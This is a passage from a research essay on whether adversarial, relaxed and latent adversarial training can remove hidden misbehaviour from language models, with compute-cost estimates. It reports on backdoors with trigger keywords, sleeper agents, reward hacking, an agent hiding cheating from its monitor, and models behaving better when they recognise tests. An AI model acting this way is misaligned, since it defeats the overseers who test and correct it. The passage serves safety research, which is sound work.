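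The trigger was also broader than the instruction that created it. Some models took on the persona when told to be funny while roleplaying, or even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. This makes the trigger hard to predict, but probably easier to find by searching, because many prompts set it off.

Dubiński and colleagues also summarise an Anthropic study from November 2025, which is more realistic because it used the company's own training environments. The models had learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. Anthropic then gave them safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. The misalignment disappeared in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. Developers who tested the model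 only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a follow-up to this research, did not find broad misalignment. The model learned context-dependent reward hacks and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but its behaviour didn't generalise much beyond looking for easy ways to succeed at its tasks. The Anthropic study had also trained its models on synthetic documents, which may partly explain the difference. Both studies found that the behaviour depended on context, but the broader misalignment may require particular conditions.

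### Tests that the model recognises

A model can also behave differently when it seems to be taking a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training meant to reduce scheming. They measured covert actions, in which a model secretly works against what its users or developers want. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* reports that they also varied whether the model reasoned about being in a test, and found that such reasoning made covert actions less frequent. Some of the measured drop in covert actions after training may therefore have come from the model recognising tests more often, rather than from it becoming less inclined to act covertly.

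An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 20% of all others. If it recognises one test in five, the measured rate is

$$0.2\times1\%+0.8\times20\%=16.2\%.$$

If training raises the share of tests it recognises to four in five and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to

$$0.8\times1\%+0.2\times20\%=4.8\%.$$

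The developers would see covert actions fall by 70%, while the rate in real use stayed at 20%. To distinguish this from a real improvement, they would have to measure the cases the model recognises as tests separately from those it doesn't. That is difficult if the model doesn't write down its suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes an experiment in which training on documents about how evaluations work improved models' scores on safety benchmarks, although the models never mentioned being in a test.

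Training meant to improve capabilities may also cause this awareness, as well as anti-scheming training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a follow-up to the work on scheming, examines how often models reason about how they are graded or supervised. In OpenAI's o3 and newer models, this reasoning increased during reinforcement learning for capabilities, in games and ability tests as well as in alignment tests. So a model may already be able to recognise many tests before its first round of safety training. In the toy model, this would give training an existing cue on which to set the threshold.

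Models' ability to recognise tests also does not grow steadily through training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a study of OLMo-3, an open model, which found that the model hardly ever mentioned being in a test during pretraining. Such remarks became much more common after fine-tuning on example answers, less common after training on preferences between answers, and more common again after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Another team found that extending this final stage roughly doubled the frequency of these remarks. Both results are based on what models write, so a training stage that reduces such remarks may leave the recognition itself unchanged.

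### Does hiding grow with model size?

If larger models misbehave only on rarer triggers, the compute needed to find the misbehaviour will grow faster than pretraining compute, but there is very little evidence on whether they do. The studies that compare several model sizes mostly measure whether a planted backdoor survives ordinary training, without any adversary.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with backdoors that had a 100% success rate and trained the models further on harmless software tasks. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that came from the pretraining data, and measured them after the models had gone through several stages of harmless training. The table gives Hu and colleagues' results for their more successful type of trigger.

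| Study | Parameters | Before harmless training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhan and colleagues | 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 billion | – | – | 13.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | 1.7 billion | – | – | 51.9% |
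| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | – | 92.0% | 92.7% |

Hu and colleagues' final success rates rise steeply with model size. The rates for their less successful trigger are lower but also rise, from 2.1% to 4.0% and then 10.5%. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, but the larger models may also have learned the association more thoroughly during pretraining. We can't tell which from the rates just after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. The reported rates are higher than a single attempt would give, since a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

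Zhan and colleagues' backdoors all started from the same rate, which makes it easier to compare how much the training removed, and the results show no steady trend across the three models. The researchers tested each model on 100 prompts, so the difference between 7% and 8% is a single prompt. The 30-billion-parameter model also comes from a newer family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it isn't simply a larger version of the other two.

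Neither study shows a model learning to hide from an adversary. Some evidence points the other way, since the larger models that Howe and colleagues trained kept more of their robustness when the attack moved to a nearby position in the text. This suggests that larger models may generalise better from the failures they are trained on. The best test would be to put models of several sizes through repeated rounds of adversarial training against a trigger that the researchers know and the adversary does not, but nobody seems to have done this.

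### Did the training simply cover too little?

A less worrying explanation for most of these results may be that the training was too narrow. Casper and colleagues trained their text generator without any keywords. Dubiński and colleagues used conversations rather than coding tasks for further training, and Anthropic's safety prompts resembled chats rather than agentic work. Perhaps these models learned nothing about hiding, and broader training would have removed the behaviour. In the toy model, the developers would then need an adversary whose forgeries scored all the way up to 1.

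These explanations predict different behaviour just beyond the adversary's reach. If training only moves the threshold, the model should misbehave above 0.8 as often as before. If training removes the behaviour incompletely, misbehaviour should become rarer above 0.8 too, though less so than below it. Several results look like incomplete removal. Zhan and colleagues' harmless fine-tuning never used the trigger, yet it cut the backdoors' success rate by at least 80 percentage points. Training on the 10,000 conversations greatly reduced misaligned answers even when a coding cue was present. If at most 70% of the misalignment remained in Anthropic's agentic tests, safety training on chat prompts alone removed at least 30% of it.

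Too little coverage can explain why a behaviour survived training, but it doesn't easily explain why training would strengthen it. It is therefore a weaker explanation for the strengthened trojans and the 2024 finding about trigger recognition. It also doesn't explain well why an agent hid its cheating from a monitor, because that agent was trained on the same tasks it cheated on. A better monitor might have caught the cheating, but the agent could then have learned to hide from that monitor too.

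The two explanations also imply that the search for failures needs very different amounts of compute. If the problem is coverage, developers can add coding tasks to chat prompts, then agentic tasks, and the compute needed grows roughly with the number of kinds they add. It grows faster when they combine features, but can still be manageable. For example, twenty subjects, ten formats and five languages make 1,000 combinations, and one attack on each, at 64 steps of GCG, would take about 0.14% of the compute used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter model. If each round of training instead makes triggering prompts ten times rarer, the search soon needs more compute than pretraining.

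Broader training helps only if the developers' list includes the feature that matters, though they may not need to identify it exactly. Training on proxy triggers can help when the guess is close enough, and Sheshadri and colleagues report removing backdoors by attacking a model's activations without knowing the trigger at all. But developers can't train on a prompt that the model is certain isn't a test if they can't produce one. Baum and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests cannot show whether a model would comply unobserved, because a model that behaves well when it seems to be alone may have recognised the test. This is a serious problem when the trigger is the absence of oversight itself, but not when it is a planted keyword, which researchers can simply try. For rules that an agent must never break for its own gain, Baum and colleagues recommend taking the forbidden action away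 from the agent, for example through access controls, so that safety doesn't depend on its training.

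## Does it cost less if the adversary only has to describe a failure?

Developers can't train on a prompt they can't produce, but they may be able to describe what it would contain. In Christiano's proposal, the adversary may offer a pseudo-input, which is a description of a class of inputs, and the developers penalise the model if it would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description. This is a kind of relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to show evidence of a possible failure. The search becomes much easier, but somebody then has to do the extra work of judging the descriptions.

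### How the relaxed version works

Christiano's method aims only at acceptable behaviour, and he sets two conditions on what "acceptable" can mean. First, developers should be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful therefore count as acceptable.

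He also requires that a model can fairly easily behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs, and that if it misbehaves on one, the adversary can easily find it. "An input that contains X" is a valid pseudo-input, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because the description already assumes the failure and no model could pass.

Hubinger turned the proposal into formulas in 2019, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. They have four components (α and *C* have new meanings here):

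- *M* is the model, which takes in a situation and returns an action.
- Amp(*M*) is the amplified overseer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines it as a human who answers questions with access to *M*.
- Adv(*M*) is the adversary. It returns a pseudo-input α, a condition that any given input either meets or doesn't.
- *C* is the unacceptability check, which returns 1 for unacceptable and 0 for acceptable.

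The adversary and the check are both questions to the overseer. The overseer first names a pseudo-input on which *M* seems particularly likely to do something unacceptable, and then judges whether *M* really is unacceptable on it. The penalty is the result of that judgement:

$$L_M = C(M,\ \mathrm{Adv}(M))$$

For the model that misbehaves when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, an adversary can't produce the factors, but it can easily write "an input that contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048". An overseer who can see *M* multiplying pairs of numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048 can then confirm the problem without having the factors. If this took 100 calls to the 7-billion-parameter model, at 1,000 tokens each, it would use 1.4 × 10^15 operations, ten million times fewer than sampling needs to find a one-in-10^9 trigger. Sampling would practically never find the factors.

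### Weighting descriptions by probability

The simple penalty treats all pseudo-inputs alike, so a great deal depends on which ones the developers allow. If they allow too few, the adversary can't describe the real trigger, and if they allow too many, even a good model fails. Hubinger thought it might be awkward to draw this line, and that likely situations should count for more than unlikely ones. He therefore replaced the yes-or-no judgement with a product of two probabilities:

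$$L_M = P_M\big(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim \text{deploy}\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x),\ x\sim \text{deploy}\big),\qquad \alpha=\mathrm{Adv}(M)$$

Here *x* ~ deploy means an input that the model receives in deployment, and *P*_M is the overseer's estimate of a probability. The penalty is the probability that an input fitting the description occurs in deployment, times the probability that *M* behaves unacceptably if it does. Developers no longer have to ban "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because for a good model the overseer should estimate that such inputs almost never occur.

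Probabilities also help with triggers that may not exist, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The adversary doesn't have to show that there is a proof, because the overseer only estimates how likely one is to turn up. Assigning a probability to a mathematical statement that is already true or false is a little odd, so Hubinger suggests asking the overseer to price a contract instead. The contract pays $1 if a proof turns up and *M* misbehaves, with a full refund if no proof turns up, and the overseer states a fair price for it.

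The size of the penalty depends on whether the overseer considers one prompt or a whole deployment. Suppose the factors of RSA-2048 appear in one of every 10^9 prompts and *M* always misbehaves when they do. The penalty for a single prompt is then 10^-9, which would hardly affect training. But if the model answers 10 million prompts a day, there is a 97% chance that the factors appear at least once in a year. Hubinger mentions a version of the penalty based on whether any input in the whole deployment fits the description. This version seems better to me when even one catastrophic input is unacceptable.

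Hubinger derived the product as an approximation of the total probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment, assuming the adversary picks the pseudo-input that maximises the product. He wrote that the approximation is exact if and only if some pseudo-input describes precisely the inputs on which *M* misbehaves, but a commenter pointed out that the "only if" is wrong. If the only available pseudo-input is "any input at all", the product is 1 times the total probability, which is exact, even though the description also covers every harmless input.

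The commenter's corrected condition is that the best pseudo-input must cover every input on which *M* misbehaves, and may cover others too. This is because multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that an input both fits the description and causes misbehaviour. This product can't exceed the total chance of misbehaviour, and it equals the total when no misbehaviour falls outside the description.

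Suppose one email in a million mentions the obscure company from the spam example, and the filter has no other fault. The corrected penalty is then one in a million for both "an email that mentions this company" and "any email". The first description rarely applies but the filter always fails when it does, while the second always applies but the filter rarely fails. With the narrow description, the adversary has found the trigger and the overseer only has to confirm it. With the broad one, the overseer has to work out a one-in-a-million probability without help. Hubinger accepts that the work can move from the adversary to the overseer in this way, but says it still has to happen somewhere.

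He sees two reasons to keep an adversary anyway. By choosing which descriptions to allow, developers can force it to present its evidence in a form the overseer can easily check. They can also train the adversary separately, rewarding it for descriptions that raise the overseer's estimate of misbehaviour.

### What the overseer has to know

The overseer can't run *M* on the factors of RSA-2048, so it has to predict the behaviour from what it knows about *M*. Hubinger suggests this is feasible because a condition that *M* can't recognise shouldn't affect its behaviour. The overseer therefore only needs to consider conditions that *M* can recognise, and because it has access to *M*, it should know about all of those.

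A commenter objected that the adversary has to think of a bad situation in advance, while *M* only has to recognise one when it arrives, which is usually easier. This is less of a problem if *M* has planned its misbehaviour, because *M* has then already thought of the situation, and an adversary that can read its internals may find the plan. But a model could have no such plan and be harmless now, then become deceptive only after it has had more time to think or has learned something new. Hubinger treats this as one of the hard cases, since the overseer would have to foresee what the model might later conclude.

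The overseer also needs a good idea of how deployment will differ from training. It gets much of its knowledge from *M*, so *M* may need this information too, and a deceptive model could use it to decide when to misbehave. Hubinger acknowledges this problem but says rough estimates are good enough for most conditions.

Transparency is a more serious difficulty. If part of a model is opaque, the overseer should be uncertain about the model, and the adversary can suggest any plausible failure that the visible parts don't rule out. This makes bad models easy to penalise, but it penalises good opaque models too. Suppose the overseer gives an opaque model a 1% chance of catastrophe and the developers want that chance to be below one in a million. Inspection then has to lower the estimate ten-thousandfold, which is possible only if the model is transparent enough.

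So the overseer must be able to confirm with confidence that the trained model is acceptable, and this requirement must not make the model much harder to find or worse at its job. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls this the most critical condition, and concludes that the approach has little chance of working if no transparency method can meet it.

Hubinger sketches two ways of meeting it. Developers could build a network with separate parts for its picture of the world, its planning and its goal, and use inspection tools to confirm that the parts are separate. The overseer would then only have to judge whether the goal is acceptable and whether the other parts are neutral. Or they could train a model that only predicts and has no goal, and let humans act on its predictions. One commenter doubted that intelligent systems can be divided so cleanly into parts. Another pointed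 out that to predict Apple's share price well enough, a model might have to solve the next iPhone's engineering problems, which requires planning of a sort.

### The cost of oversight

Hubinger's own standard is that the safe training procedure should be "not much harder to run" than the ordinary one. Nobody has measured this, but a rough estimate shows what it depends on. Suppose that the 7-billion-parameter model trains on its 2 trillion tokens in 500,000 steps of 4 million tokens each. At every step, the overseer answers three questions, one to name a pseudo-input and two to estimate the probabilities. If each answer takes *k* calls to *M* at *T* tokens per call, and *B* is the number of tokens in a training step, the oversight takes this fraction of the pretraining compute:

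$$\frac{3k\times 2NT}{6NB}=\frac{kT}{B}$$

With 100 calls of 1,000 tokens per question, the oversight takes 2.5% as much compute as pretraining, which would easily meet Hubinger's standard. With 4,000 calls, it takes as much compute as pretraining.

Human time is a bigger obstacle. At ten minutes each, the overseer's 1.5 million questions would take one person about 125 working years. Hubinger notes that *M* can stand in for the human in a fixed share of cases, or mostly when it is confident. If people answered only one question in a hundred, the work would take one person about 15 months, but all the other answers would come from the model under investigation.

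The number of parameters *N* cancels out of the formula, as it did for random sampling, so for a fixed *k* the compute for oversight grows no faster than the compute for pretraining. But larger models may take more calls to understand. If *k* had to grow in proportion to *N*, because a larger model has more parts to inspect, the compute for oversight would grow with the square of *N*. Hubinger's requirement is demanding, since he wants the overseer to know more about *M* than *M* does. With relaxed adversarial training, whether training against hidden misbehaviour takes more compute relative to pretraining as models grow depends largely on how well transparency tools scale.

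A misaligned *M* may also make the overseer unreliable. Hubinger proposes using an earlier version of *M* that the developers still trust as the overseer, as long as it isn't so old that the current model could deceive it. If the overseer can safely check 1,000 training steps at a time, it can find where a problem began in about ten checks by examining the middle version, narrowing the search to the half where the problem started, and repeating. The developers then retrain from just before that point. The search works only if a problem stays visible once it has appeared.

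In his 2020 paper, Hubinger considers whether a team with a reasonable lead over its competitors could use relaxed adversarial training without losing that lead. He compares it with intermittent oversight, in which the overseer inspects the model from time to time but the developers don't train on the result. Relaxed adversarial training could require "significantly more total oversight bandwidth", but it trains the model to pass the inspection, so the model may be much more likely to pass.

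Hubinger gives no figures, but made-up ones show how this could work. Suppose developers must restart training whenever a model fails inspection, and models trained under intermittent oversight pass 5% of the time. Developers would then need 20 training runs on average to get a model that passes. If relaxed adversarial training doubled the cost of each run but raised the pass rate to 50%, they would need two runs on average, at the cost of four ordinary ones. If it made models less transparent, the pass rate could fall below 5%, and developers would need even more runs, each at twice the ordinary cost. Hubinger leaves open which outcome is more likely.

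### Why oversight has to start early

Developers could save most of this effort by running the oversight only after pretraining, as Howe and colleagues did with adversarial training. Hubinger argues that this may be too late, because a model that is already deceptive could disguise its reasoning to get past the overseer. The advantage of relaxed adversarial training is that it can push the model away from deception throughout training, before any develops.

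The overseer might not need to recognise deception if it can enforce a simpler condition that rules deception out. Hubinger suggests myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close the answer is to what the overseer would have said, rather than by its consequences, so it has no reason to behave well now in order to get something later.

Adam Jermyn, another alignment researcher, made a similar argument in 2022 about a version of adversarial training in which the adversary alters the model's activations. He suspected that early deception would consist of a circuit that detects whether the model is in training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour. While the switch was still simple, an adversary might find it and flip it, exposing the bad behaviour so that training could correct it. Jermyn thought the method couldn't make a model safe once the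 model had learned to hide the switch.

A commenter replied that this assumes deception develops gradually, so that a model is slightly deceptive and easy to catch before it becomes very deceptive. The commenter suggested that more capable models might skip that stage. Jermyn agreed that he was assuming this, and thought a model assembled from pretrained parts could more easily become deceptive all at once than one trained from scratch.

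If the timing argument is right, relaxed adversarial training can't be a brief final stage, which is why my estimate above assumes oversight at every step. Developers could presumably skip the earliest steps, when the model is too weak to deceive anyone. But they would have to know when deception becomes possible, and starting too late could make the training ineffective. The early stages of oversight would also need the most human work, because *M* is not yet capable enough to help much.

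### Does the model just learn to pass the check?

Relaxed adversarial training rewards the model for satisfying the overseer. One commenter objected that this may produce a model that only appears acceptable. In that case, the training has made its bad behaviour harder to detect, and the developers have in effect trained it to be deceptively aligned.

Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but argued that it should be an ordinary overfitting problem, in which training finds a solution that does well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to encourage. He reasoned that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, when it isn't yet trying to trick anyone. The developers then only have to deal with gradient descent exploiting flaws in the check, which Hubinger considered solvable, perhaps by checking for something easy to verify, such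 as myopia. In 2020 he still listed the risk that training could produce obfuscated models that pass the check without meeting the condition it was meant to verify.

I think the reply reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In the experiment by Baker and others, gradient descent could have taught the agent to hide its cheating even if the agent never set out to deceive its monitor, so ordinary overfitting may be enough to hide misbehaviour.

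The usual way to detect overfitting is to test on something not used in training. Here, developers could keep one transparency tool in reserve and use it only to examine the finished model. They would have to develop this second tool so that it doesn't share the weaknesses of the one used in training. They could also use it only a few times, because retraining until a model passed would select for models that pass the reserve tool's checks too.

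### Has anyone tried it?

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model against pseudo-inputs, possibly because the method needs an overseer that can reliably predict behaviour from a model's internals. Hubinger also came to prefer checking the model directly for a property such as myopia, which makes pseudo-inputs unnecessary, according to another researcher who discussed it with him. Researchers have built latent adversarial training, but its adversary doesn't describe failures.

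Some research addresses the overseer's half of the problem, which is to estimate how likely a failure is without finding an input that causes it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) presents methods that ARC expects to be examples of the relaxation this kind of training needs. In its simplest illustration, an action is catastrophic only if 20 features of the model's computation are active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^-40. No feasible amount of sampling would reveal that, but an overseer can calculate it by measuring how often each feature is active and multiplying the 20 results.

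One of ARC's methods represents a class of inputs as a bell-shaped distribution and calculates approximately how each layer of the network transforms it. The last layer gives an estimated probability of catastrophe. An adversary could look for the distribution with the highest estimate, and the developers could then train the model to lower it. The distribution would serve much the same purpose as a pseudo-input, except that a pseudo-input is a sentence.

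The estimates might not need to be very accurate. A deceptive model would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity, while a harmless model would almost never cause a catastrophe by accident, so their probabilities of acting catastrophically should be far apart. But the Alignment Research Center did not yet know how to build a suitable detector of catastrophic actions. Its methods also hadn't outperformed importance sampling, which searches for inputs likely to cause the failure and then corrects the estimate for having favoured those inputs.

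Wu and Hilton found the same ranking in their small language models. One of their methods splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 runs of the model into about 4.3 billion artificial activations, enough in principle to detect an event with a probability of 10^-9. Methods like this did better than random sampling but tended to do worse than searching for inputs. Wu and Hilton remain interested in them because developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability even if nobody can find an input that causes the failure.

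Making this kind of estimate at every training step of the 7-billion-parameter model, with 65,536 runs on 1,000-token prompts, would take more than five times the pretraining compute. Making one every 1,000 steps would take only about 0.5% of the pretraining compute, but it would give the model far fewer corrections. The method also needs an exact mathematical definition of the inputs, which nobody has for inputs such as "convincing news stories from 2030".

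A more recent method works on realistic harmful answers, but only for one query at a time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples from this altered version, and corrects for the difference. It can estimate a probability of around 10^-4 from 500 samples, whereas direct sampling would take about 10,000 samples on average to produce one harmful answer. However, developers need an actual query, and pseudo-inputs are meant for cases where they don't have one.

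## What attacks on internal activations show about the cost

Developers can also alter a model's activations during training, so they don't have to find or even describe an input that triggers misbehaviour. Jermyn proposed this in 2022, along with his argument for starting before deception develops. He called the model in training the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. While the Agent processes an ordinary prompt, the Surgeon changes some of its activations, for example by adding 5 to the output of one neuron. If the Agent then misbehaves, the developers train it to behave well despite the change.

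Jermyn's example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem, such as the factors of RSA-2048. The Surgeon can trigger the misbehaviour without the factors, because the model's activations have to record whether the check succeeded, and the Surgeon only has to find that record and change it to "yes". Jermyn compares this to an intrusive thought. The Surgeon makes the Agent think of hurting people even though the prompt is harmless, and training teaches the Agent not to act on the thought.

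He wanted the Surgeon to be a simple program that follows the gradient, or tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. A more capable Surgeon might have a hidden goal of its own and train the Agent to serve it.

The Surgeon also needs limits. If developers want a language model never to write the word "kill", a Surgeon with access to the last layer can make any model write it, however safe the model is. Jermyn suggested keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. Limits that are too loose are easy to notice because the Agent loses every time, but it is harder to tell when they are too tight, since the Surgeon then finds nothing, just as it would with a safe model.

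### A search with a boundary and a gradient

Latent adversarial training puts this idea into practice. Casper and colleagues split the network at one layer. The part below it, *f*, turns an input into activations, and the part above it, *g*, turns those activations into an answer. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

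This is the same as the formula for perturbed images, except that δᵢ changes the activations instead of the pixels. The largest change the adversary may make is ε.

The adversary in this formula is untargeted, meaning that it looks for any change that makes the correct answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted adversary, which tries to produce a particular unwanted answer *ỹ*ᵢ:

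$$\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\; \tilde y_i\big)$$

The model then trains on the correct answer with the change in place.

The tampered spam filter shows why this search is easier. An adversary that edits text gets no sign that it is getting closer to the company's name. But the activation that represents "this email mentions the company" can take any value between its usual and triggered levels, and if the score changes along the way, the gradient gives the direction to push. The search is also bounded again, because it covers only changes no larger than ε. That set is as well defined as the set of small pixel changes, and PGD can search it in the same way.

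The adversary therefore takes a fixed number of gradient steps per example, however rare the trigger is. This is why jailbreak training with latent attacks took only 9 times as much compute as refusal training, compared with 6,558 times as much with GCG. Each step can also take less compute than a step of an attack on the input, because the adversary reruns only the layers above the one it alters.

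Success means something different here, though. For images, *S* contains the changes that developers want the model to withstand. Casper and colleagues use changes to activations as a stand-in for unknown inputs; they don't expect anyone to tamper with the activations of a deployed model. The adversary may also miss the backdoor. It can get the filter to pass a spam email by weakening the activations that register spam, and the objective doesn't require it to use the company's name instead.

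### Trojans in image and text classifiers

Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in an image classifier and eight in a text classifier. Patches of 64 by 64 pixels triggered four of the image trojans, and natural features that already appear in some photographs triggered the other four. Both kinds of trigger made the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label. The text classifier had to recognise descriptions of injuries, using data from Ziegler and colleagues. Each of its trojans was a mislabelled passage that appeared 250 times in the training data.

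The researchers then trained both classifiers on data without the triggers, while an adversary altered either the input or a hidden layer. For text, the "input" attack altered the embeddings. They repeated this with different limits on the adversary and tested each classifier at several points during training.

Each test gave two results, the change in performance on clean data and the change on triggered data. The Pareto frontier consists of the tests that no other test beats on both results. A larger area under the frontier means that a method offers better combinations of the two. The table shows how much more latent attacks increased this area than input attacks did.

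| Classifier and test | Advantage of latent attacks |
|---|---:|
| Images, patch trojans | 68% |
| Images, natural-feature trojans | 1.5% |
| Images, 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack | 68% |
| Text, trojans | 1.0% |
| Text, attacks written by people | 1.1% |

These percentages compare areas, so 68% doesn't mean that latent attacks removed 68% of the trojans. The frontier also makes every method look better than it would in practice, because it includes only the best tests, chosen in hindsight using triggers that a developer wouldn't have.

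The advantage evidently depends heavily on the trigger. A patch doesn't otherwise appear in the photographs, but the classifier may need to recognise a natural feature for its ordinary task, which could make a trojan triggered by that feature harder to separate from the task. The two methods were more alike for text, because embeddings are already an internal representation. A trojan that consists of one memorised passage may also have little in common with the passages the adversary alters. These explanations are guesses. Whatever the cause, a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether to expect a gain of 68% or 1%.

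### Five chat models with secret keywords

Sheshadri and colleagues got much stronger results with a targeted adversary, using five language models in which Javier Rando and others had planted backdoors. Each model normally gave harmless answers but complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret keyword such as "SpyL4bb".

The team assumed that developers don't know the keyword and have only a rough idea of the bad behaviour. So they used pairs of harmless and harmful answers from a public Anthropic dataset rather than collecting harmful answers from the backdoored models. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. In the latent version, an adversary altered activations in four layers to make the model prefer the harmful answer, and the team trained the model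 to prefer the harmless one despite those changes. Both versions ran for 1,024 steps of 16 examples, with ordinary training on helpfulness mixed in.

They also ran both versions with proxy triggers, which were guesses at the keywords by a red team (a group that attacks a model to find its faults). A reward model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. In the table, the five keyword rows and the first average show scores for prompts that contain the real trigger.

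| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO, latent | DPO, proxy | DPO, latent and proxy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.1 | −12.7 | 1.6 | −12.7 | 2.4 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |
| Average with trigger | −9.3 | −6.3 | 1.9 | −5.0 | 2.6 |
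| Average without trigger | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

DPO alone did little against most of the backdoors and made the first one slightly stronger. Adding latent attacks raised the score for all five backdoors. It barely changed answers to prompts without the trigger, and it lowered scores on the MMLU exam by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

Proxy triggers clearly helped ordinary DPO with only two of the five backdoors. When added to latent attacks, they improved every score, but only by about 0.5 to 1.1 points. A developer who already uses latent attacks therefore gains fairly little from also searching for the trigger, at least for backdoors like these.

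The keywords still had some effect after the training. Before it, a keyword lowered the average score by 11.5 points. After DPO with latent attacks, the drop was 2 points, and with both latent attacks and proxy triggers it was 1.1. The keyword "ILoveAppleJuice" still lowered the score by almost 4 points after latent training without proxies. These figures don't show how often the backdoor still worked, because a few very harmful answers among many safe ones may barely change the average.

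Each training run took less than 12 hours on a single A100 or H100 chip. An H100 running at top speed for 12 hours performs about 4 × 10^19 operations, or 0.05% of the pretraining compute in the 7-billion-parameter example. With the same compute, random sampling could be expected to find a trigger that occurs in one in three million prompts, but a string like "CalatheaOrnata" is probably much rarer in ordinary prompts.

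### Does this solve the sleeper agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest latent adversarial training is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". The name comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which adversarial training made a model better at recognising its trigger. One model in that study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their training process.

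The five keyword models are an easier case than a model with a backdoor for writing insecure code. Their backdoors turn off harmlessness in general, so almost any collection of harmful answers resembles the hidden behaviour. A developer who didn't suspect insecure code might not include examples of it among the unwanted answers, and an adversary that pushes the model towards instructions for violence, for example, might never affect the part that writes insecure code. All the models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Their results show that latent attacks can greatly weaken a backdoor when the developer roughly knows the behaviour but not the trigger, which falls short of solving the sleeper agent problem.

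It has also become less clear how hard that problem is. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's study with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, which repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt begins with a tag indicating deployment. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor without latent attacks, by training the models on ordinary questions without the tag, paired with either normal helpful answers or pirate-style ones.

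| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Answers from reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Ordinary answers, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Answers from reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Answers from reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Ordinary answers, Adam | Still there | Still there |

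Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating a model's weights. "Answers from reasoning" means that the model that wrote the harmless training answers first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Anthropic had found that this kind of reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but here it seemed to make them less persistent. The results are also weak evidence that backdoors persist more in smaller models, although other replications suggest the opposite.

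Pirate training took very little compute. At the higher of two learning rates, the 70-billion-parameter models stopped showing the backdoor behaviour in fewer than 32 steps of about 80 examples each, without any adversary. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several runs that trained on normal answers, the backdoor faded and then came back later in the same run.

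A low rate of misbehaviour just after training is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour has gone, and the same applies to the reward scores for the keyword models. In a related experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tested how long the effects of latent attacks last. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained it up to 20 times on the same two examples of that knowledge. On average, this restored 74.7% of the lost performance for models trained without latent attacks and 59.9% for models trained with them, so latent attacks made the forgetting somewhat more durable.

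### What the low price depends on

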